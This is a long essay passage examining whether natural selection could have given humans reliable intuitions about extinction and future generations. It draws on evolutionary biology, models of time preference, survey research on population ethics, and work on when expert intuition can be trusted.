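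Human ancestors may once have come close to extinction. Robson and Robalino cite a genetic study in which researchers inferred that, just under a million years ago, the population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 and stayed there for roughly 100,000 years. Other geneticists dispute this. Even if the inference is correct, the crash favoured caution only if cautious individuals were more likely than others to be among the surviving 1%. If they survived only because of where they lived, their descendants would not have inherited better judgement about catastrophes.

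The biologist George C. Williams made the classic case against adaptations for the good of the species in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). V. C. Wynne-Edwards had proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. Williams objected that an animal that ignored the limit would leave more descendants than its restrained neighbours, so restraint would become rarer even if the population later ran short of food.

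Williams accepted that some traits help populations last. Fast deer escape predators, so a herd of fast deer will probably outlast a herd of slow ones. But deer evolved to be fast because speed benefits the individual deer, and the herd's survival is a by-product. Williams recommended treating a trait as a group adaptation only when selection among individuals cannot explain it. He also thought that selection among individuals is usually much stronger than selection among populations, because individuals are far more numerous and replace one another far more quickly.

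If Williams is right, the wish for humanity to survive is probably not an adaptation for saving humanity. It could still be a by-product of another trait, such as love for one's own children, as in the spillover account of optimistic longtermism.

### When adaptation leads to extinction

Selection among individuals can produce adaptations that drive the population extinct, which biologists call "evolutionary suicide". Competition among trees shows how this can begin. Each tree gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, so selection favours height. But a forest of tall trees receives no more sunlight than a forest of short ones, and its trees have put resources into trunks that they could have put into seeds.

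Trees' race to outgrow one another stops long before they die out. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams showed in a 1994 model that such a race can continue until the population dies out. When larger individuals take resources from smaller ones, selection can keep increasing body size even though being large has other disadvantages and the population is shrinking. An individual that stayed small would slightly reduce the total burden on the population but lose most of its own share of the food.

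In 1999, William Muir and Richard Howard used data from medaka, a small fish, to describe another way natural selection can lead to extinction. They modelled an added gene that makes males larger and more attractive to females but makes their young less likely to survive. In their model, 60 fish with the gene could join a wild population of 60,000 and drive it extinct in about 40 generations. The gene spreads because males that carry it father more young, but fewer of those young survive, so the population shrinks.

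Laboratory evidence also comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When it starves, its cells gather and some turn into hardy spores, while many others die. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) mixed normal bacteria with strains that cheat by contributing less and forming more than their share of the spores. Over repeated cycles of starvation and growth, some cheating strains persisted with little effect, and others died out. In some mixtures the whole population went extinct.

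Nobody knows how often selection drives populations extinct in nature, since populations that destroy themselves leave little to study. But the models and the bacteria show that selection does not always make populations likely to last, because a trait can keep spreading until the population dies out.

### Selection among groups and lineages

Williams's opponents can reply that populations which destroy themselves leave room for populations that don't. This is group selection, in which groups with a certain trait outlast or outgrow groups without it. For example, a population might be split into many separate groups, some careful and some careless. Careful groups have 1% fewer offspring, while careless groups have a 5% chance of dying out in each generation, after which survivors from other groups settle their land. If nobody moves between living groups, careful groups spread, because losing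 1% of their offspring is a smaller loss than the average of 5% that careless groups lose to extinction.

Migration can reverse this. A careless newcomer in a careful group of a hundred has a 1% advantage, and if the newcomer's line survives, it will make up half the group after about 460 generations. The group may then send out careless migrants of its own. John Maynard Smith showed in 1976 that, much as in an epidemic, the selfish trait spreads if an average selfish group converts more than one other group before it dies out.

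House mice may meet this condition. A male with one copy of a gene variant called the *t* haplotype can pass it to about 90% of his offspring instead of half, but males with two copies of some versions are sterile. The variant is rarer in the wild than expected given this advantage. Richard Lewontin argued in 1962 that this is partly because small groups die out when all their males are sterile, and Williams accepted the mice as convincing evidence of group selection.

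A breeder can also create the right conditions by keeping groups from mixing and making each animal's chance to breed depend on its group. Hens in crowded cages often injure one another, and choosing the best individual layers can favour the most aggressive birds. In an experiment published in 1996, Muir instead selected whole cages of related hens by how well they did together. Within a few generations, the share of hens that died in a year fell from 68% to 9%.

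Selection can also act among species. Many plants in the nightshade family cannot fertilise themselves, but self-fertilising species have repeatedly evolved from them because a plant that needs no partner has an immediate advantage. Emma Goldberg and colleagues found in 2010 that self-fertilising lineages also go extinct much more often, which helps explain why they have not replaced the others. Williams himself later accepted selection among lineages. The nightshade example is the closest known parallel to what the survival argument needs, because a trait with a short-term disadvantage persists by making extinction less likely.

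This parallel requires many species that differ in the trait. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving human species, and it has too few extinct relatives for selection among species to have shaped a complicated attitude to the future. Such selection can also do no more than preserve or remove traits that have already appeared for other reasons.

Selection among human groups is more plausible. Samuel Bowles estimated in 2009 that fighting between groups caused about 14% of deaths among hunter-gatherers, and argued that this was enough to favour people who made sacrifices for their group. Some human loyalty and caution may have evolved this way. But a disposition that saves one group by helping it defeat another is not a disposition to protect humanity, and it could make extinction more likely if the groups have nuclear weapons.

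### How far ahead evolved preferences look

Even a precaution that protects only a person's own descendants requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later, so whether selection favours it depends on how the two compare. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994) tried to calculate this. He assumed that human preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that no mutation that changed them could spread. He considered a mother who can give something up now to benefit her daughter one generation later, when the daughter reaches the mother's current age.

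A rare gene that disposes the mother to make this sacrifice has a one-half chance of being in her daughter too. If the population is growing, each later birth also makes up a smaller share of it. The gene neither gains nor loses when

*c* = ½ × e^(−*ρT*) × *b*

where *c* is the cost to the mother's survival, *b* is the benefit to the daughter's, *T* is the length of a generation and *ρ* is the population's growth rate. If the population is stable, *ρ* is zero and *b* must be twice *c*. The mother should therefore give a benefit to her daughter half the weight of the same benefit to herself now. As an annual discount rate, this is

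*i* = (ln 2)/*T* + *ρ*

If a generation lasts 28.9 years, as it did in Taiwan in 1906, the rate is 2.4% a year. Rogers considers this close to real long-term interest rates.

The derivation assumes that the mother knows who will benefit, that the effects are small, and that mother and daughter are equally wealthy at the same age. Rogers relaxes the first assumption by letting the benefit go to whichever descendant, or the mother herself, would make the best genetic use of it. Young adults should then discount faster than older people over short delays. For instance, a woman of 20 should value a survival benefit at age 40 at about half its undiscounted value. For delays of more than 50 years, people of every age should discount at roughly 2% a year.

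Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment of the same title, raise two serious objections to the 2% rate. The first is that a mother of 20 could save for her newborn daughter for 20 years, while a mother of 30 could save for 30 years. Halving a benefit over 20 years implies a rate of 3.5% a year, and halving it over 30 years implies 2.3%, so no single interest rate can balance both choices. They also object that Rogers treats all offspring as equally valuable to the mother's genes, although children who receive more help are more likely to survive.

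Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, find that sexual reproduction may make people more patient. Each child carries only half of a parent's genes, so selection leads parents to put more resources into their own survival and fewer into their children's. Adults are then likely to live longer, which gives them more reason to wait for later rewards.

### Why catastrophes can make people impatient

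Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, set relatedness aside and ask when a person should have children. Someone who postpones a birth might die first, and if the population grows in the meantime, the child will be a smaller share of it. If all risks are independent, selection favours discounting the future at the death rate plus the population's growth rate. Annual death rates among modern hunter-gatherers are about 1% at age ten and 4% at sixty, and average population growth over human prehistory was close to zero. The predicted discount rate is therefore well below the 12% to 20% that some studies have found in modern people.

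Shared risks can explain part of the gap. Suppose a population grows quickly for long periods and rare disasters then kill the same fraction of every age group. The disasters keep long-run growth near zero, but delaying children brings no advantage, because the disasters are as likely to kill children born late as children born early. Anyone who delays still falls behind during the years of growth. Selection therefore favours more impatience than the long-run growth rate and the average death rate would suggest.

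In Robson and Robalino's rough calculation, a population would grow by about 5.5% a year if women had 0.15 daughters a year between the ages of 15 and 45 and nobody died before 45. Ordinary deaths at 2% a year, combined with either a 5% annual chance of a disaster that killed half the population or a 1% annual chance of one that killed 97%, would reduce long-run growth to zero. Selection would then favour a discount rate of about 5.5% a year, at which a benefit a hundred years away counts for 0.4% as much as the same benefit today.

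This result is a problem for the survival argument, which implies that a history of catastrophes should have made people care more about the long run. In the model, catastrophes that people could do nothing to escape would have made them care less. However, the model covers people's own births and consumption, not what they think society owes to later generations. Robson and Robalino mention the economist Nicholas Stern, who argues on philosophical grounds that governments should use a rate close to zero.

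### Forty generations of halving

If the weight of a benefit halves in each generation, as it does in Rogers's simplest case, a benefit 1,000 years away (40 generations of 25 years) keeps 2⁻⁴⁰ of its weight, or about one part in a trillion. Evolved preferences would then place almost no weight on the far future.

Rogers's model doesn't support this conclusion. He calculates discount rates only up to when the ancestor would be about 100 years old, and includes five generations of descendants. His method also assumes that ancestors often faced choices with the delay in question and that genes leading to bad choices became rarer. Prehistoric people could move food or effort from one decade to another, but they had no thousand-year investments for selection to act on.

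The one-in-a-trillion figure is also the weight of a benefit to a single descendant. In a stable population, a couple has on average two surviving children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so the number of lines of descent doubles each generation while relatedness halves. After 40 generations there are about a trillion lines, many leading to the same people. A person's expected genetic contribution to the whole population therefore stays the same. Extinction would end all these lines at once, so the halving of relatedness gives no reason to expect people to be indifferent to it. A better reason to expect indifference is that preventing extinction helps everyone's descendants equally and so gives no gene an advantage.

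### Hanson's forecast of longer views

Hanson thinks selection may eventually produce more patience. In 1997 he accepted the discount factor of two per generation for sexual reproduction, but noted that something that copies itself whole has no such reason to discount. He reasoned that as people find other ways to pass on information, selection should favour longer time horizons.

Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, applies this to nations, firms, religions and other cultural units. Returns on investment have long been higher than economic growth, so an organisation that simply saved could buy a large share of the future cheaply, but few do. Hanson's favoured explanation is that cultures learn slowly and have not yet found reliable ways to make long-term plans or to stop people from stealing the savings. In another post, *Long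 Views Are Coming*, he predicts that competition will in time favour units that can plan far ahead, and that once such units dominate, people will stop tolerating avoidable existential risks.

Hanson himself raised a possible obstacle in a 1997 message. Ideas spread from person to person, and he observed that an idea with only a 10% chance of being in a given future host should be even more impatient than a gene, which has a 50% chance of being in each child.

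The problem of the preparers also applies to Hanson's forecast. A patient investment fund gains on its rivals by saving, because it keeps the returns. But if it pays for asteroid defence, its impatient rivals survive too and have more money left. Competition would favour such spending only if the fund owned so much of the future that its own benefit exceeded the cost, or if it could make others pay their share. Hanson's process also needs time, and humanity will have that time only if it survives a period when, by his account, most powerful organisations take short views.

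### Which kinds of caution could have evolved

Selection's effect on a precaution depends on whom the danger threatens and whom the precaution protects.

| Danger | Whom the precaution protects | Does selection favour paying for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accidents | The person who pays | Only if it raises the average number of descendants |
| A drought or famine that strikes a whole family line | The payer's own line | Yes, even if it lowers the average |
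| The collapse or defeat of one group among many | Everyone in the group | Only if groups differ, mix little and often die out |
| The extinction of the species | Everyone | No, except as a by-product |

Selection could therefore have given people a strong reluctance to risk everything their family depends on, and perhaps some willingness to sacrifice for their group. The third step of the survival argument is sound for these cases but fails for human extinction, which is the case the asteroid funder has to judge.

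This also weakens the earlier reply to the adviser who recommends following expected values. The presumption in favour of the funder's reluctance to gamble with humanity rested on the fate of type C, whose members all die together. But type C loses to type A only because the disaster spares A. If the disaster killed both types, selection would have favoured C's faster growth for as long as anyone was alive. The funder's reluctance may still be wise, but since no ancestor survived by having it, the case for it has to rest on the arithmetic of repeated risks to humanity.

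## What people's intuitions about extinction and future people are

If selection shaped intuitions about humanity's future, surveys of ordinary people should show signs of it. Buhler suggests in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* that selection would favour the view that people should "save humanity and increase population size". If it did, most people should consider extinction exceptionally bad and prefer larger populations to smaller ones. The survival argument also predicts that people will accept losses now to make humanity more likely to last. Psychologists have gathered evidence on all these predictions, mostly while studying other questions.

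### Whether extinction is much worse than near-extinction

Most people think that human extinction would be bad. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans said so. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found somewhat lower figures of 69% and 66% in two American samples (185 and 251 people) and 70% in a Chinese sample of 143. Fewer than one in ten called extinction good. The rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, considered it neither good nor bad.

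Schubert and colleagues also asked whether extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that leaves survivors. They adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who counts only deaths should choose the first. But only the second includes the loss of humanity's future, and Parfit thought it was the greater difference.

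Some participants considered other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everybody died. In a fourth, they read that survivors would recover and live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression. The table gives the share who judged the second difference greater, and so found extinction uniquely bad.

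| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American sample 855 and the Oxford sample 196. A fourth group had only 71 people, recruited mainly through effective altruist channels.

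When first asked, most members of the public treat extinction as a somewhat larger mass killing. They seem to be thinking about the victims, because more of them find extinction uniquely bad when the victims are zebras or when humans are sterilised and nobody dies, though the increase for sterilisation was not statistically significant in the American sample. Their answers also depend heavily on how good they expect the future to be. In the first survey, people who expected a better future considered extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

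This sensitivity doesn't make the intuition reliable. The participants responded sensibly to what researchers told them about the future, but nobody can tell the asteroid funder how good the real future will be. A version of the study in which the survivors' descendants were miserable would show more clearly whether people favour survival regardless of what follows.

### Paying for survival

When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority for governments and society. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this and guessed that it spends 2%. These answers fit the survival argument well.

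People's intuitions look different when extinction competes with other problems. In the sample of 251, participants ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. They ranked it low even though they thought it could happen. The median American put the chance of extinction in the next hundred years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. But the median American would make it the top priority only if the chance were at least 30%, and the median Chinese participant only if it were at least 40%. The asteroid risk of one in a million is 300,000 times smaller than the American threshold, although a problem can deserve some money without being the top priority.

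Maureen Cropper and colleagues (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households and found that the median respondent considered saving one person today as good as saving six people in 25 years, or about 45 people in 100 years. These ratios imply discount rates of roughly 7% and 4% a year, both higher than the 2% in Rogers's model of evolved preferences. But Shane Frederick (2003) asked about the same trade in several other ways and got widely varying answers, some of which showed little or no preference for people alive today. The ratio of 45 to 1 therefore partly reflects how Cropper's team asked the question. Respondents may also have favored people alive today because they expected better medicine to save the later people anyway, not because they valued later lives less.

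*Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people judge others particularly harshly for favouring future people over present ones, even if helping future people does more good.

In The Conversation (2026), researchers conclude from two surveys of 1,000 American adults in total that Americans care substantially about future generations but underestimate how much others do. One group gave their own views and another guessed what the average American thought. According to Good Good Good's *New study*, one question listed the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and asked participants how many belonged inside their "moral circle". Participants could include a generation without giving anything up, so these answers are compatible with the low ranking of extinction.

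### Creating happy and unhappy people

Fenwick's argument from neutrality about new lives assumed that many people see nothing good in creating a happy person. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested this in two of the nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and judged how one more person would change it. On a seven-point scale where 4 means no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08, so the good and the harm were judged about equally large. In the other, 369 people considered either an empty world or one with ten billion people. The results were similar, though people who considered the empty world reacted more strongly.

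The economist Dean Spears, whose research Caviola and colleagues review, asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% considered both the child's future happiness and suffering morally relevant. Only 15% thought that suffering alone mattered.

Strict neutrality about creating happy people is much less common among the public than its popularity in philosophy suggests, but support for creating them is also fairly weak. In the first survey by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans averaged 4.45 out of 7 when asked whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better. David Reinstein, summarizing two outside evaluations, calls the population experiments a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about such intuitions.

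People are more demanding when they judge a whole world. Caviola and colleagues described a world where people were either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, participants thought about 75% of people would have to be happy for that world to be better than no world. Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so the researchers repeated the experiment with mild feelings that participants accepted were equally intense. The average requirement fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. By the average standard, a future with 60% happy lives and 40% equally miserable ones would not quite be worth having, although its total welfare would be positive if happiness and misery count equally.

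People require an even higher ratio of happy to unhappy people when they imagine creating the world themselves. The advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a study in which people wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world. People can apparently think a world is good and still be unwilling to take responsibility for creating it.

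### When larger numbers stop mattering

In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 789 Americans chose which of two civilisations should come into existence, one ten times the size of the other. Both would last for millions of years with plenty of space and resources. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with an average of 5.12 on a scale where 4 means indifference. The average fell to 4.33 for ten million against one million, and to 3.71 for ten billion against one billion, a slight preference for the smaller civilisation. The median participant's ideal size was 1.5 million. When everyone was unhappy, the preference for the smaller civilisation grew stronger as the numbers rose. Some participants mentioned overcrowding, even though they had accepted there would be none, so this worry may explain part of the result.

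People's judgements also respond too little to numbers in more familiar cases. The same paper reviews research in which people would pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In another study, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, apparently because they focused on the proportion saved.

Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction easier to appreciate. They first asked half of their 1,000 American participants how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die before preventing it should be society's top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But a 9.5% chance that eight billion people die means 760 million expected deaths. Someone who used that number as their threshold and counted only expected deaths would not make saving the city the top priority,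 even if its destruction were certain. The exercise did not change how participants divided resources between extinction and other problems.

Some philosophers conclude that people should ignore their intuitions about huge numbers. *Intuitions about large number cases* (Pummer, 2013) quotes John Broome, who thinks there is "no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers". Pummer defends one such intuition. Many people feel that two years of torture for one person is worse than any number of mild, minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person. A sceptic replies that nobody can imagine billions of years of hangnail pain, so people picture a few hundred years and underestimate how bad it would be.

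Pummer grants that nobody can imagine such numbers, so he argues by extrapolation. People can compare the torture with four years' worth of hangnail pains, then with 8, 16 and so on up to 128. If some larger number would seem worse than the torture, their confidence that the torture is worse should fall as the numbers approach it. For many people, it stays the same. They therefore have reason to think they would still judge the torture worse even if they could imagine any number of pains.

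A critic can try to extrapolate in the other direction. Perhaps 10,000 hangnail pains seem worse than one second of torture, 20,000 worse than two seconds, and so on. Pummer answers that many people lose confidence in these comparisons once the torture lasts minutes or hours.

Another objection, suggested by the bird study, is that confidence might stay constant because people have stopped noticing the numbers. Pummer could reply that people in such studies usually see one number each, whereas someone who works through his series watches it grow. This is reasonable, but his method then creates a problem for optimistic longtermists. The average preference for the larger happy civilisation weakened at each step and reversed at a billion, so extrapolation would suggest that trillions of happy people are worse than billions. Longtermists would do better to rely on a principle, such as that more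 happy lives are better if other things are equal. Pummer points out that sceptics accept similar principles about pain, since nobody has to picture seven billion hangnails to know that they are worse than 100,000.

### First answers and second thoughts

Caviola and colleagues tested the effect of reflection by telling some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. Of the 461 participants, 248 judged unhappy populations and 213 compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with larger but less happy populations. When the larger population was 100,000 people at 70, those who answered intuitively slightly preferred the small population, while those who reflected slightly preferred the large one. When it was a billion people at 50, both groups preferred the small population, but those who reflected did so less strongly.

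In a further experiment with 482 people, half of the participants chose between a world of 1,000 extremely unhappy people and a world with the same people plus 1,000 others who were slightly less unhappy. They tended to choose the second world, which has a better average but much more misery. Yet when asked in general terms, they said that adding unhappy people is bad even if they are less unhappy than the average. About a third of this group gave both answers, which are inconsistent. Reflection did not significantly change the choice between the two worlds.

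Reflection also seems to affect how people judge extinction. In Schubert and colleagues' British and American samples, people who scored better on problems with a tempting wrong answer, like the widget puzzle, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. A short reminder about the long term roughly doubled the share who held this view.

Teaching people to calculate expected value had less effect. Coleman and colleagues gave some of 568 Americans ten to fifteen minutes of training in the method and told them to use it. Most did well on the practice problems, but they gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for untrained participants. Perhaps they could not apply the method to such an unusual risk, or perhaps their priorities did not depend on these estimates.

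If selection influenced gut reactions more than considered judgements, these results pose a problem for Buhler. Most people's gut reaction is that extinction is not uniquely bad, and longtermists disagree. An evolutionary debunking argument would then apply more naturally to the public's view than to the longtermist one. Still, people rely on other intuitions when they reflect on one, and reminding participants about the long term may also hint at the answer the researcher has in mind.

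### How far people inherit these judgements

An intuition that all humans inherit should appear in very different cultures. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people to rate twelve principles about future generations from 0 to 6. The respondents came from three advanced economies (Japan, France and the United States) and four emerging ones (India, China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates). One principle was that people alive today must not cause humanity and civilisation to end. Its average rating was 5.06, and it varied less between countries than any other principle, from 4.60 in Japan to 5.27 in South Africa.

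This is the best evidence for a widely shared intuition in favour of survival, but participants approved of nearly every principle, and even the least popular averaged 4.71. The samples from the four emerging economies were also younger and more urban than those countries' populations. And someone can accept a duty not to destroy humanity without accepting a duty to pay for asteroid defence or taking a view on whether a larger population is better.

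Some people accepted the principles but resisted the cost. Hiromitsu and colleagues asked which principles would be persuasive if a government used them to justify raising taxes to limit climate change. About 9% chose none, though many of them had rated the principles favourably. Of those who chose none, 18% mentioned tax when explaining their answer, compared with 3% of the other participants.

Agreement between countries could come from shared circumstances or teaching as well as from genes. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, describe a principle of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy in North America that people should act as stewards for the seventh generation. Concern for the future also changes with people's situation. In the 2026 paper on poverty, Law and colleagues analysed surveys of 123,502 people in 34 countries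 and found that those who placed themselves higher in society felt more obliged to make sacrifices for future lives. In an experiment with 1,264 Americans, those randomly assigned more resources gave more to future generations, though not proportionately more. Researchers writing in The Akron Legal News report that short exercises increased moral concern for future generations in six countries. None of this rules out selection, because an inherited disposition can respond to circumstances, but upbringing and wealth could explain much of the variation.

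*Beliefs about a brighter future for all humanity as an evolutionary adaptation* considers the possibility, close to Buhler's, that optimism about humanity evolved. The researchers asked 18,981 people in 68 nations how well humanity will be doing in 1,000 years, and examined whether the answers are related to how common disease was in each country's past. Culture could produce such a relationship, so finding one would not by itself be the evidence of heritability that Fenwick asked for.

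Twin studies provide more direct evidence. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability is

*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*_f)

where *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins' scores and *r*_f is the correlation between fraternal twins' scores. If these are 0.5 and 0.3, heritability is 0.4. Studies of general moral attitudes disagree. Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found little evidence that people inherit the importance they attach to values such as care, fairness and loyalty, while Zakharin and Bates (2023) found strong heritability for the same kind of values. Neither study was about extinction or future people.

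Low heritability today would not prove that selection had no influence. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people comes from genes, and strong selection can remove genetic differences. The number of legs people have, for example, is hardly heritable, because genes give almost everyone two and most people with fewer have lost one through accident or illness. Attitudes to extinction still differ a good deal, and a twin study could show whether genes explain any of that difference.

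### How well the findings fit the evolutionary arguments

Buhler's suggestion fits the evidence that most people want humanity to survive and mildly favour adding happy people. But a disposition to increase the population should not disappear once a civilisation reaches a few million. The spillover account fits the evidence better, because love for living people would make extinction seem terrible without making a tenfold increase in strangers seem attractive. It also explains why people focus on the victims. A finding by Hiromitsu and colleagues gives it only weak support. Parents rated a group of principles about survival and avoiding harm only about 0.1 points higher than other people did. The difference was twice as large for a group about fair distribution and general well-being, so having children does not seem to go with a special concern for survival.

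The survival argument fits what people say about extinction in general, but not what they say when they have to give something up. Its defenders could reply that ranking government priorities is a poor test, and that the evolved intuition is a reluctance to risk everything. None of these experiments tested that reluctance. Researchers could ask people to choose between steady growth and a policy that makes everyone richer but carries a 1% risk of extinction in each generation. If most people refused the policy even after seeing its higher expected value, that would show the intuition exists, though its origin would still be uncertain.

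Few people strictly hold that adding new lives is neutral, so this view weakens both arguments less than it first seems to. If it were common, it would be evidence against selection for wanting larger populations but not against selection for wanting humanity to last, because a person can see no value in adding happy people and still think it terrible for humanity to end. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, one of the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad was the loss of all human progress, which would be just as complete if the lost future had contained a million people instead of a trillion.

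## Whether instincts tested in familiar conditions work in new ones

A chess grandmaster's intuitions deserve more trust than a beginner's because thousands of games have corrected them. Prehistoric people faced some problems repeatedly, and natural selection may have corrected their descendants' intuitions in a similar way. The survival argument depends on those intuitions being reliable in the far future, which will differ greatly from anything prehistoric people faced.

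### When intuitive judgement is reliable

Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, distinguishes "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones. In a kind environment, people get accurate and timely feedback that corrects their automatic responses, while in a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can become confident in responses that are badly wrong.

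Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), repeat an example that Hogarth borrowed from the physician Lewis Thomas. An early 20th-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, so he infected them, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

In later work, Hogarth advised people to trust an intuition when their past experience represents the present situation well and came with plenty of valid feedback. The doctor had seen the right kind of patient, but his feedback was worthless. A driver with thirty years on dry roads has had good feedback, but that experience doesn't represent driving on ice.

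Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong, while Gary Klein studied people with excellent intuitions, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues, and enough practice to learn them. Chess meets the first condition because the same patterns lead to similar results in game after game. A grandmaster also meets the second, having learned an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about 10,000 hours, while a beginner has yet to learn them.

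Practice does not help if there are no valid cues to learn. Experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, although at first they couldn't explain how. A stock trader may have as many years of experience but lack reliable public cues to learn from, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it.

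People can feel as confident in unskilled intuitions as in skilled ones. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. The funder could feel just as strongly that neglecting asteroids would be reckless, whether or not that feeling was a good guide.

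Skill in one task may also fail to carry over to a similar one. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters facing a blaze in a skyscraper whose steel structure had unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. They knew a great deal about fires but had never had a chance to learn how such a building would behave.

One argument for trusting evolved intuitions is that deliberate reasoning fails too. Hogarth argues that people may not know the correct rule for a problem, or may apply it wrongly, and that such errors become more likely as the problem seems more complicated. Someone who misplaces a decimal point can end up much further from the truth than someone who guesses. A slightly biased intuition could therefore beat careful analysis of a very hard problem, and few problems are harder than predicting the next million years. But this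 favors intuition only if its bias is small, and without feedback nobody knows how large the bias is.

### Selection as a substitute for personal experience

Newborn babies suck without practice, so a useful response does not always require personal feedback. Hogarth thinks some automatic responses are inborn, though many and perhaps most are learned. Selection can replace feedback when people with a bad response leave fewer descendants than people with a good one.

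Kahneman and Klein's two conditions have counterparts for evolved instincts. The problem must have occurred often with roughly the same cues, and responding well to it must have led people to have more descendants than their neighbours. Rotten meat meets both conditions, because it smells much the same in every generation and the person who eats it is the one who falls ill.

According to *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar*, a set of lecture slides on moral psychology, evolved intuitions are accurate mainly in situations that were frequent and important in human experience. For example, people are better at predicting the path of a ball that leaves a straight tube than one that leaves a curved tube. Many expect the ball from the curved tube to keep curving, but it goes straight. The slides suggest that moral intuitions should likewise be reliable about sharing food in small bands or raising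 children cooperatively, but not about trolley problems or climate change.

The physical half of this comparison has better support, because anyone can test a physical intuition by rolling a ball through a tube. Natural selection could have favored intuitions about sharing food that kept families fed, but a moral realist would still have to explain why those ways of sharing were morally right. The slides quote the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks there must be some evolutionary advantage in getting at least some basic moral truths right. Street's dilemma challenges this claim.

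Human surroundings have also changed faster than selection usually works. According to the slides, people lived as hunter-gatherers for about 12,000 generations. Cities have existed for only 240, and for the first 232, fewer than 2% of people lived in them. If half of a population had a disposition that suited city life and gave its carriers 1% more children, its share would rise only from 50% to 52% in eight generations. Selection can be faster when the advantage is larger. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood became common among some herding peoples within several thousand years.

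Natural selection would not have rewarded good judgement about the far future even with more time. Like a precaution that protects the whole species, such judgement benefits other people's descendants as much as one's own. In a 2004 model of human ancestry, Douglas Rohde and colleagues found that anyone who lived more than several thousand years ago is now an ancestor of either everyone or no one. A woman whose wise choice 10,000 years ago improved life today therefore gained no reproductive advantage from that improvement over a neighbour who chose badly, because if both women have living descendants, those descendants are the same people.

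Selection may still have shaped abilities that people use in long-run decisions, such as noticing when a partner is cheating or a leader has become too powerful. The funder could reasonably rely on such an ability when choosing whom to hire to build the asteroid system. The same ability is much less useful for judging whether the system will make the world better in a million years.

### DiGiovanni's two conditions

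In 2025 DiGiovanni proposed a test for such judgements that takes account of unawareness. Nobody who eats a sandwich has thought of everything that might follow, yet people are right not to worry that it will kill them. DiGiovanni gives two reasons why someone can trust an intuition on this scale:

1. People understand the mechanisms. They know roughly what food does to a body, and it would be arbitrary to suppose that some hidden process makes an ordinary sandwich deadly.
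2. People have a record of success in similar cases. They have solved countless everyday problems, and the surprises have mostly been small variations, not complete reversals of what they believed.

A record of past success can justify trust by itself when nothing suggests that the new case is different. People trusted willow bark and other remedies on that basis before anyone knew the chemistry. A chess grandmaster has both a record from past games and full knowledge of the rules.

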